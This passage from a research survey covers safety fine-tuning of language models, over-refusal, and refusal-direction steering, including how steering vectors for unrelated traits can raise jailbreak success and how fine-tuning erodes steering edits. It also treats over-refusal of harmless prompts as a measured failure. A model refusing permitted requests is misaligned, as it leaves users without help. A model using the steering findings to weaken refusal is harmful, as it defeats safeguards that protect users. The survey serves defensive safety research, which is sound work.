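| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved 76% to 93% of the full set's reduction in attack success. Yin and colleagues call this comparable, which is nearly true in percentage points, but attacks still succeeded two to six times as often as they did against models trained on the full set. Their main comparison also has no random sample of 700, so it doesn't show how much the selection method contributed. Ten examples had a large effect on s1.1-7B, so an arbitrary 700 might have done well here too.

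Returns to safety data can flatten just as quickly in models with no safety training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, started from a Llama model with only basic instruction tuning. Training it on 2,400 random examples from the TRIDENT-Edge dataset brought its average unsafe rate to 2.3%, and using all 19,000 lowered that only to 2.0%. Small gains from more data are therefore poor evidence that earlier tuning has left a model little room to improve.

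The curve also depends on what the extra data contains. WildJailbreak has 262,000 examples, including harmless prompts that look harmful. Training on the full set instead of 2,400 examples cut the Llama model's unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.7% and its over-refusal from 36.8% to 28.5%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the unsafe rate barely changed, but over-refusal fell from 33.2% to 28.5%.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

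Safety training took s1.1-7B from refusing none of the XSTest prompts to refusing between 19% and 70% of them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training prompts. A model trained to refuse "How do I get into a locked car to steal it?" may associate refusal with the locked car as well as the theft, and then refuse to help a driver who has lost their keys. Such cues, called refusal triggers, may explain why more refusal training can be counterproductive in a tuned model. The model already refuses the thief, so it has little left to learn about theft from more examples, but they can still strengthen its association between refusal and harmless wording.

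The natural remedy is to add harmless prompts that share those cues. In *STAR-1*, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests into similar but harmless ones. Adding up to 915 of these to the original 1,000 raised the average share of XSTest prompts that two models handled without over-refusing from 68.9% to 78.1%. Reasoning accuracy also rose slightly.

Li and colleagues tested the same idea with a fixed total of 2,400 examples. They compared training their Llama model on safety data only, on harmless but alarming prompts only, and on an even mix of the two.

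| Training data | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half and half | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Alarming but harmless prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the safety data lowered safety by 2.3 points and halved over-refusal. The last examples of either kind brought too little benefit to justify their drawbacks, and a developer should expect the same from adding more refusals to a model already trained on plenty of them.

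Other methods show a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* compares two of them on reasoning models. SafeChain reduced refusals of benign requests but gave limited protection, while R2D made models refuse more harmful requests but often many more benign ones too.

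### Tuned models that still improved

Wu and colleagues also trained three vision-language models that started at different levels of safety. They gave each model the same supervised training on 20,000 examples, then preference training on the full dataset. The table shows safety scores averaged over eight tests and three seeds.

| Model | Original | After supervised training | After preference training |
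|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5 | 87.1 | 96.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8 | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0 | 90.5 | 96.4 |

Supervised training made the least safe model much safer, helped the middle one less and made the safest one less safe. Their safety scores converged, as toxicity rates did after fine-tuning on Dolly. Training probably moves every model towards the safety level of the training answers, which makes a model that starts above that level less safe.

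The results on JailBreaKV, one of the eight tests, support this explanation particularly well. The test uses disguised requests, and Qwen3-VL was the least safe of the three original models on it, scoring 60.0 against 72.5 for each of the others. The same training raised Qwen3-VL to 63.2 and lowered Qwen2-VL to 54.3 and InternVL to 62.9, so both the order of the models and the direction of the return had reversed. A general rule that safer models are harder to improve wouldn't predict this, because Qwen3-VL was still the safest model overall.

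Preference training then improved all three models, raising Qwen3-VL's score by 5.8 points. It rewards a model for preferring the better of two answers, so it is less limited by the answers' average quality. The choice of data still mattered, since RLHF-V, an older preference dataset, changed each model's score by less than half a point.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) reports safety gains in text models that had already been through DPO, the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Training on about 2,000 preference pairs from the Egida dataset, which the team built, reduced attack success by 10% to 30%. The computing cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. The test used topics and attack styles that weren't in the training data, so the models hadn't just memorised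 particular attacks.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' choice of prompts probably helped. They ran each model on the training prompts, kept those that drew an unsafe answer, and used that answer as the rejected half of the preference pair. This concentrates training on failures that earlier tuning missed rather than on requests the model already refuses. Even so, the gain depended strongly on model family and size. All four models had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so knowing that a model is "already aligned" is not enough to predict how much another round will help. Their automated judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

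### Starting alignment or training data

In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained three of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones. Further training worsened over-refusal least in the models that started out safest, which suggests that earlier tuning does not always make the problem worse.

| Model | Harmful answers before training | XSTest over-refusal | Rise |
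|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9% | 5.6% → 22.8% | 17.2 |
| 8B | 49.5% | 3.2% → 17.4% | 14.2 |
| 14B | 36.9% | 2.6% → 12.6% | 10.0 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that better-aligned models learn fewer false associations from the safety data. This is plausible because a model that already distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can rely less on crude cues. But the safest model was also the largest, and the 7B model trained for ten passes through the data while the others trained for five. The gap between the 8B and 14B models is also small enough, on 250 XSTest prompts, to be partly due to chance.

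Size may be the better explanation. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that two 14B models with different histories over-refused at similar rates after STAR-1 training, 15.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 15.9% for Qwen3-14B, averaged over XSTest and a similar test. But the paper doesn't give their rates before training, so the match could be a coincidence.

The evidence that the data mix matters is stronger, because several studies changed the data and kept the model fixed. Replacing half of the safety examples with harmless ones halved over-refusal in Li and colleagues' Llama model. In the Arabic study, training on refusals alone raised every model's B above 90, while training on mixed data kept it far lower. But training on the same proportions of helpful answers and refusals lowered Fanar's B by 20 points and raised Llama's by 15. That difference must come from the models, and the most obvious explanation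 is that Fanar had many needless refusals to unlearn.

"Starting alignment" therefore combines two rates, H and B, that should be kept separate. A high starting H leaves less to gain from more refusals, while a high starting B leaves more to gain from helpful answers. A model that starts with both high can improve on both with the right mix, as ALLaM did. The opposite responses of Llama and Qwen 3B to DPO show that these two rates leave much unexplained.

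None of these studies used the same safety data to train copies of one model that differed only in the amount of prior safety training. That experiment would separate the effect of starting alignment from the effects of model size and family, and the saved copies of OLMo 3 from each training stage would make it practical.

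## How post-training changes what steering does

Safety training changes the activations that steering acts on, so a steering vector that worked before training may afterwards point in the wrong direction, act at the wrong layer or be too strong. Steering is also a convenient way to study the effects of earlier training, because researchers can apply the same vector at the same strength to several versions of a model without changing any weights.

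### Extracting and adding a refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference, at one layer and one token position, between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Steering changes each activation h to

h' = h + αv

where v is the direction, often rescaled to a standard length, and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it towards answering. The later layers process h' as they would any other activation.

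Steering requires fitting a direction, a layer and a strength. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a direction for every layer and token position, then kept the direction that changed refusal most.

### Reusing a base model's direction on a tuned model

Du and colleagues then added each model's own direction, or its base model's, while the model answered 100 harmless prompts. A high refusal rate in this test means the direction controls refusal, not that the model is safer.

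| Model | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The two tuned Llama models were easier to steer than the base model when steered with their own directions, so post-training had not made refusal harder to control. The losses came from reusing the base model's direction, which had a very low cosine similarity to the tuned models' directions.

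If this similarity is 0.1, adding the base direction at strength α moves the activations only 0.1α along the tuned model's refusal direction. Nearly all of the change is in other directions, and raising α tenfold to compensate would multiply that unwanted change by ten too. A method fitted on a base model can therefore fail on the tuned version, even if both models have the same layers and the code runs without an error.

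The similarity between two models' directions does not fully predict what steering will do. The base direction made the supervised Llama model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, even though it differed greatly from that model's own direction. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the model prone to refuse and that DPO reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But two teams made these models separately from the same base, so many other differences could explain the result.

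Token position may also have contributed to the poor transfer. In Llama, the best direction for the base model came from a different token position than the best direction for the Instruct model. But transfer was also poor in Gemma and Qwen, where both versions used the same layer and position, so token position can't be the whole explanation.

Post-training doesn't displace every direction in this way. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction separating true statements from false ones. On six datasets, steering Llama-Instruct with the base model's version of this direction changed its true-or-false answers about as well as steering with its own. Base models already represent truth and falsehood, whereas developers train refusal into the tuned model, so it makes sense that the refusal direction moves more.

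*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning and reports that it drifts steadily, with the largest shift in the early stages. A steering vector can therefore go out of date after a short training run.

Reusing a steering direction works better when the two models are more similar. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a test on Llama-2-7b-chat, an already tuned model, after further training on medical data. The layer that carries refusal can change during such training, so the researchers added the original chat model's direction at the medical model's new layer. Attack success fell from 31 to 4 for GCG, an automated method of writing adversarial prompts, but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% on another test. A developer may therefore be able to keep the old direction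 and search only for the new layer.

Transfer can also be partial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) covers vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors moved from instruct models to their base models gave 28% to 38% of the gain that the base models' own vectors gave.

### Steerability at each training stage

Making a new steering vector for each version of a model avoids stale directions, but training can still change how steerable the model is. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tests a method for steering honesty on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B. The base model scored 0.0 for steerability, possibly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. On the Instruct branch, the score was 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end of training. The corresponding scores on the reasoning branch were 4.2, 1.2 and 6.4.

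The paper's hypothesis is that safety-focused training installs filters on the Instruct model's output, while reasoning training keeps the internal structure flexible. The scores don't support this very clearly, because DPO lowered steerability by about 70% on both branches, and the branches diverged only at the final reinforcement learning stage.

Tuning can also make steering stronger. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruct models on the directions that control which software tool they call. At the last layer used for steering, these directions aligned with the target word's output direction 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly in instruct models as in base models. Replacing activations also changed output scores more in the instruct models.

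### One base model, three kinds of safety training

Released models differ in too many ways to show which part of post-training affects steering. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, dealt with this by training three base models themselves: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They gave each one three kinds of training:

- plain supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
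- reasoning-based fine-tuning, in which the examples explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering it;
- ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that raises the odds of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

The supervised versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different dataset of 11,179 prompts.

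Nguyen and colleagues steered the Gemma and Qwen models at two sets of five layers: "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is largest relative to the model's typical activations, and "execution" layers, where swapping in activations from a different prompt changes refusal most. The execution layers usually come later. The table gives the results of raising α from 0 to 20 at the recognition layers, on 250 disguised harmful prompts. General accuracy is the score on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

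| Model and training | Attack success | Fall in points | Log-odds shift | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain | 43.2% → 35.2% | 8.0 | −0.34 | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 18.8 | −1.00 | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 0.4 | −0.14 | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, plain | 32.8% → 5.6% | 27.2 | −2.11 | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 1.6 | −0.07 | 64.5% → 59.0% |
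| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 8.8 | −0.87 | 49.5% → 34.0% |

In Gemma, steering helped the reasoning-trained version more than the plain one, even though the reasoning-trained version started out safer. In Qwen, steering helped the plain version more, and the reasoning-trained version hardly responded. The type of safety training clearly affects how steering works, but the effect also depends on the model.

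The choice of layer may explain part of this reversal. Steering Gemma's execution layers cut attack success by only 5.2 points in the reasoning-trained version and 3.6 in the plain one. A change made at an earlier layer passes through more of the network, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's written reasoning amplifies it further. In the reasoning-trained Qwen, the recognition and execution layers were the same late ones, so there were no earlier recognition layers to steer.

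They conclude that recognition layers are consistently the better target, but Qwen's results are less clear. Steering at the execution layers cut attack success by 10.8 points in the plain version and 10.4 in the ORPO version, with no loss of general accuracy. In the ORPO version, steering at the recognition layers cut attack success slightly less and reduced general accuracy.

Steering towards refusal had almost no room to improve Gemma's ORPO version, because only 3.2% of attacks succeeded without it. With steering, 2.8% succeeded, a difference of one prompt out of 250. If steering had shifted the log-odds as much as it did in the reasoning-trained version, about three attacks would have succeeded instead of seven, and a test of this size can't reliably distinguish those results.

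This Gemma version's main problem was over-refusal, so the safety vector was most useful for steering away from refusal. With α at −20, refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The same change in the plain Qwen version lowered over-refusal by 19.6 points but raised attack success by 8.4 points.

The reported results for steering towards refusal cover attack success and general accuracy but not over-refusal. The reasoning-trained Gemma began with an over-refusal rate of only 0.8%, so that rate had plenty of room to rise. The model's 18.8-point gain could reflect better judgement, or it could come partly from refusing more requests in general.

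### Steering a single attention head

Nguyen and colleagues also steered one attention head at a time, choosing heads that had strong effects on refusal. In the plain Gemma version, steering at a strength of 15 lowered attack success only slightly, from 36.0% to 35.2%. In the ORPO version, steering one head away from refusal raised over-refusal from 30.8% to 33.2%, the opposite of the intended effect.

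They attribute the failures to redundancy. In both versions, many heads and feed-forward blocks contribute to refusal by similar amounts, so the other components can compensate when one changes. Researchers call this the Hydra effect. They add that, in the ORPO version, the push may have moved the head's activations outside the range that the refusal mechanism uses.

Redundancy fits the pattern of contributions, but the experiments don't test it directly. A direct test would measure how the other components respond while one head is steered. The apparent reversal in the ORPO version is also weak evidence, since it amounts to six more refusals among 250 prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO model twice with matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

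The unsteered baselines raise a similar doubt. Setting α to 0 should leave a model unchanged, yet the plain Gemma version had an attack success rate of 43.2% in the layer tests and 36.0% in the single-head tests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the code that intercepts the activations. This 7.2-point gap is nearly as large as the 8-point gain from steering this version, though attack success fell at every step as α rose. The gap casts less doubt on the 18.8-point gain.

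Steering whole layers in Llama eliminated nearly all of its general accuracy. At α = 10, accuracy had fallen from 35.5% to 0% in the plain version, from 31.5% to 4% in the reasoning-trained version and from 28.5% to 0% in the ORPO version. Random guessing on four options would score about 25%, so the models had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that Llama's safety and knowledge representations partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that α was too high, because the same α has a much stronger effect on a model with smaller activations.

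All nine models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and every steering result comes from a single run. Larger models could have more redundancy or separate safety from knowledge more cleanly, but these experiments can't show which. They also leave out reinforcement learning, which is part of the training of most current chatbots.

### Dose and response

A single value of α gives one point on a curve. If each unit of α adds a fixed amount k to the log-odds of refusal, the refusal rate is

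p = 1/(1 + e^(−(L₀ + kα)))

where L₀ is the log-odds without steering. The curve is S-shaped: flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and flat again near 100%. A well-tuned model starts on the upper flat part for harmful prompts and on the lower one for harmless prompts, which is why the earlier log-odds example gained little on H and lost much more on B.

In *Genesis Steering* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that look dangerous. With one vector, refusal was 22% at a strength of 2, 59% at 4, 99% at 6 and 100% at 8. The successive gains were 37, 40 and 1 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the last step would wrongly conclude that the vector had stopped working.

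*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues against dividing one model's gain by another's, because the ratio depends on the dose and becomes unreliable near a ceiling. The alternative is to compare the models' whole dose-response curves and measure how far tuning has moved the curve along the dose axis. If a base model needs a dose of 5 to refuse half of a set of prompts and the tuned model needs only 2, tuning has moved the curve by 3 units. The vector may work as well as before, with the tuned model starting further along the curve. If no dose brings the tuned model near the base model's maximum, steering has lost some of its effect.

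Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found a loss of this second type when they used steering during training. They trained models with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset in which some examples reward compliance with unsafe requests. In some training runs, they also applied a refusal vector to strengthen refusal despite those examples. They measured how often the trained models refused at different steering strengths.

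The curves were roughly S-shaped, but the vector had less effect on models trained with it switched on. Extracting a new vector from the trained model restored some of the lost effect, but not all of it. The drop therefore came partly from an outdated direction and partly from a weaker response to steering.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a plausible reason. They had applied the vector while the model processed the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Because the vector and the data pushed in opposite directions, training could lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to the vector. Applying the vector to the rejected answers instead kept it more usable. A vector used for steering during training may not still work as a safeguard after release.

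### Past the peak

Some behaviours weaken again when steering becomes too strong. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of famous people. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. On average, the target behaviour increased at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting styles, benefited from stronger steering.

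When a behaviour's response to steering follows an inverted U, a dose that helps a base model can harm a tuned one. As an invented example, suppose the behaviour's score is x(12 − x), where x is a model's total position along the steering direction, so the score peaks at x = 6. A base model starts at x = 0 and a tuned one at x = 4. A dose of 5 raises the base model's score from 0 to 35 but lowers the tuned model's from 32 to 27. A dose of 2 would have raised the tuned model's score to 36, so the reversal comes entirely from using a dose chosen for the base model.

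Bas and Novak tested one model at one layer, so they didn't measure whether tuning moves a model along this curve. They also found that, for a "vegan" persona, the best steering strength was higher for vectors built from more examples. A tuned model's best steering strength may therefore depend on the quality of the new vector as well as on the model's training.

Refusal doesn't always show this downturn, perhaps because refusals are short and formulaic. The scoring method can also hide the downturn. At high strength, single-head steering made the plain Llama model repeat "I" over and over, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that software that searches for refusal phrases could count such text as a refusal.

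The damage shows up earlier on a general test of ability. In the plain Qwen version, raising α from 0 to 10 at the recognition layers cut attack success by 17.2 points with no loss of general accuracy. Raising it from 10 to 20 cut attack success by another 10.0 points, but general accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30.0%.

### Steering written into the weights

Developers can build some steering changes into a model's weights, so nothing extra has to run when the model is in use. Others may then fine-tune that model. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruct models to strengthen a direction for brief answers. They then trained each edited model further, either with supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset or with RLHF. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to prompts that asked for brevity.

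| Model | Original | After edit | Edit, then supervised training | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

The edits still shortened answers after RLHF in all five models. Edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after this training and unedited models averaged 95.9, so RLHF alone doesn't account for the short answers. Supervised training preserved 73% of the effect on average. All three Llama models kept the full effect or became even briefer, while SOLAR returned to its original length. Qwen also lost most of the effect, but its answers were so short to begin with that they changed by only about 10 tokens.

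Glass and colleagues argue that whether an edit survives depends on how strongly the new training data oppose it. The supervised dataset had few examples that worked against brevity. About 0.1% of the examples more directly opposed a separate edit to refusal behaviour, which kept only 31% of its effect after supervised training, compared with 98% after RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, so this comparison doesn't show that RLHF itself preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of opposing data, and their argument doesn't readily explain why SOLAR lost its brevity while the Llama models kept theirs.

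Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any of the 20 runs, even when the old behaviour came back. The models must have recovered that behaviour in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. A check of the weights would have found SOLAR's brevity edit nearly intact even though the model no longer gave brief answers. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering again along the same direction would not restore the lost effect, because the recovered behaviour may no longer depend on that direction, but they didn't test this.

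## Overlap between the directions that interventions act on

A steering vector built for one behaviour often changes others, because a model represents many behaviours along directions that aren't fully separate. Two safety methods can therefore act on some of the same activity inside the model, and if both remove it, the second has less to remove. A method built for another purpose can also weaken refusal if its direction partly opposes the refusal direction.

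### Adding and removing overlapping directions

Suppose one method removes direction u from a model's activations and a second method then removes direction v, where u and v are vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Removing u also removes 0.8², or 64%, of v's squared length, leaving 36%. If activations vary equally in every direction, the second method then removes only 36% as much variance as it would have alone. With a cosine similarity of 0.2, it would remove 96% as much. Removing v also puts back some of u, so a developer who wants both gone needs to remove the whole plane that contains them.

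Adding one vector doesn't reduce how far a second one moves the activations. If u and v are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, adding both at strength 5 moves the activations 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 units along u. If the combination gives a diminishing return, it must come from how the model responds, such as the flat top of the S-shaped refusal curve described in the previous section. Overlap also makes it easier to overshoot, because each vector moves the activations further along the other's direction.

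Adding a steering vector that has a negative cosine with the refusal direction lowers the refusal component. With a cosine of −0.3 and a strength of 10, it lowers the component by 3. That would cancel a refusal vector added at strength 3, even if the steering vector was meant for something unrelated to refusal.

### Overlap between small subspaces

A single direction is often too simple a description of a behaviour, so researchers also use subspaces, which contain every combination of a few directions. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are k perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, then

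overlap = (1/k) × ‖B₁ᵀB₂‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The result is also the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. To find these angles, take the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on.

Two planes whose principal angles have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 have an overlap of (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. For single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine, so cosines of 0.8 and −0.3 give overlaps of 0.64 and 0.09. Squaring removes the sign, so overlap can't show whether an intervention will strengthen or weaken another behaviour.

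### Removing one kind of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, used this measure on six instruct models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their main results, they compared refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive, and against a platform's policy. They gave the model each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then took the difference in activations at the last token. For each kind of refusal, the two main directions of variation in these differences defined a plane.

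They then removed one plane at a time while the model ran and measured the change in the decision margin between the answers "REFUSE" and "COMPLY". The table gives the average size of the change.

| Model | Average overlap between kinds | Change for the same kind | Change for other kinds | Change from removing a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
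| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing the plane for one kind of refusal affected the other kinds 91% to 96% as much as it affected that kind. Removing random planes had almost no effect, so the effect was specific to the refusal planes.

The overlaps in the table leave out the part of each plane most tied to the final decision. Every comparison between complying and refusing contains that decision, so two kinds of refusal would look alike even if they had nothing else in common. Sharma and colleagues pooled all five kinds of refusal, found the two components most strongly correlated with the decision margin, and removed them before calculating overlap. In Llama-3-8B, removing them lowered the average overlap from 0.833 to 0.667.

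However, they made this correction only when measuring overlap. The planes they removed from the running models still contained the decision component, so some of the large effects on other kinds of refusal probably came from disrupting the decision. A smaller test separated the corrected planes into shared and private parts. Removing the shared part changed both kinds of refusal in a pair, while removing a private part often had a more specific or one-sided effect. This test is better evidence that intervening on one kind of refusal affects another through the directions they share.

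The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but the reverse effects were small. Overlap between two planes is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference. It also predicted the size of the effects poorly. Its correlation with effect size was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, or about 18%, 4% and 3% of the variation.

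Sharma and colleagues explain the effects better by also considering the angle between the removed plane and the decision subspace. In Llama and Gemma, strong effects occurred mainly when overlap was high and this angle was small. The angle can explain asymmetry because it depends on which plane is removed. The rule combining overlap and angle is still a hypothesis, because the pattern was weaker in Mistral and reversed in several cases in their appendix on larger models, where stronger effects were associated with larger angles.

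Measurement noise may be part of the problem. After resampling the prompts and refitting the planes, the overlap for the same kind of refusal averaged 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. In Llama and Mistral, this is hardly higher than the overlap between different kinds. The resampling test used one layer, while the other figures average over twelve, but the comparison suggests that the method barely distinguishes some kinds of refusal.

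Removing more directions also made the intervention less specific. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction per kind changed the margin by 2.1 for the same kind and 1.2 for the others. Removing three per kind changed it by 4.2 for the same kind and 5.1 for the others.

### Steering vectors that change refusal

Different kinds of refusal would naturally be expected to share directions. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in vectors for other behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They added these vectors to six chat or instruct models responding to 100 harmful prompts. Attack success usually changed by less than 15 points on plain prompts. With simple jailbreak templates, it rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the vector.

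For each vector, they calculated how quickly attack success changed with steering strength, then fitted

slope = γ₀ + γ₁ × cosine with the refusal direction

A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how strongly vectors affected attack success in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, but only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the slope on the cosine (γ₁) was −125, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 12.5 points more, per unit of strength, than a vector perpendicular to refusal.

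These fits are for prefix injection, the attack with the clearest results, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The coefficient grew in magnitude with model size, reaching −193 in Qwen2.5-32B, and Li and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity in larger models. But their formula adds each vector at its original length, so the larger models may have been steered more strongly.

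To test whether the refusal component was the cause, Li and colleagues removed it from each steering vector and steered again. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and 15% to 25% in the other models. The cosine was a good warning sign for these vectors, but most of the effect on safety remained without the component it measures. They suggest that refusal has other dimensions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component.

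The same vectors also changed how often the model refused harmless prompts. The vector for steering against LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards refusal and sharply increased these refusals, while the vector for steering towards self-awareness did the opposite. A vector that lowers attack success may therefore just make the model more reluctant to answer.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to learn which part of a steering vector causes the damage instead of assuming it is the standard refusal direction. Their method, CAST, searches for a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusal of harmful prompts, while limiting how much steering effect is lost and how many more harmless prompts are refused. They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven attack conditions. The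 table gives average attack success.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Vector without refusal direction | Vector after CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

CAST removed nearly all the added risk in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. On average, it kept 88% to 113% of the intended change in behaviour, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors.

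Li and Kasneci conclude that the damaging part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results support this in practice, but CAST's objective also rewards more refusal than the unsteered model shows, so the method may do more than remove damage. When they dropped both limits for Llama's corrigibility vector, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points and the intended behaviour reversed.

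CAST found a different direction for each of three behaviours. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, which gives overlaps (squared cosines) of 0.06 to 0.71. Averaging the three directions and removing the result from a new sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B cut the increase in attack success caused by that vector from 10.6 to 4.7 points. The reduction is useful, but a correction learned for one set of vectors transfers only partly to another.

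Removing a larger subspace didn't help much. For Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by a further 1.9 points but more than halved the intended effect. Removing four or eight directions lowered attack success no more than removing one.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, reach a less favourable conclusion about cosine similarity. They measured 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, about 50 of them had a vector that reliably changed its target behaviour. They applied each vector at five strengths, and a separate model scored the answers on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

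Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction in a smaller control test. Many of these effects followed one broad pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or more terse.

In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both signs correctly. On held-out behaviours, the best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

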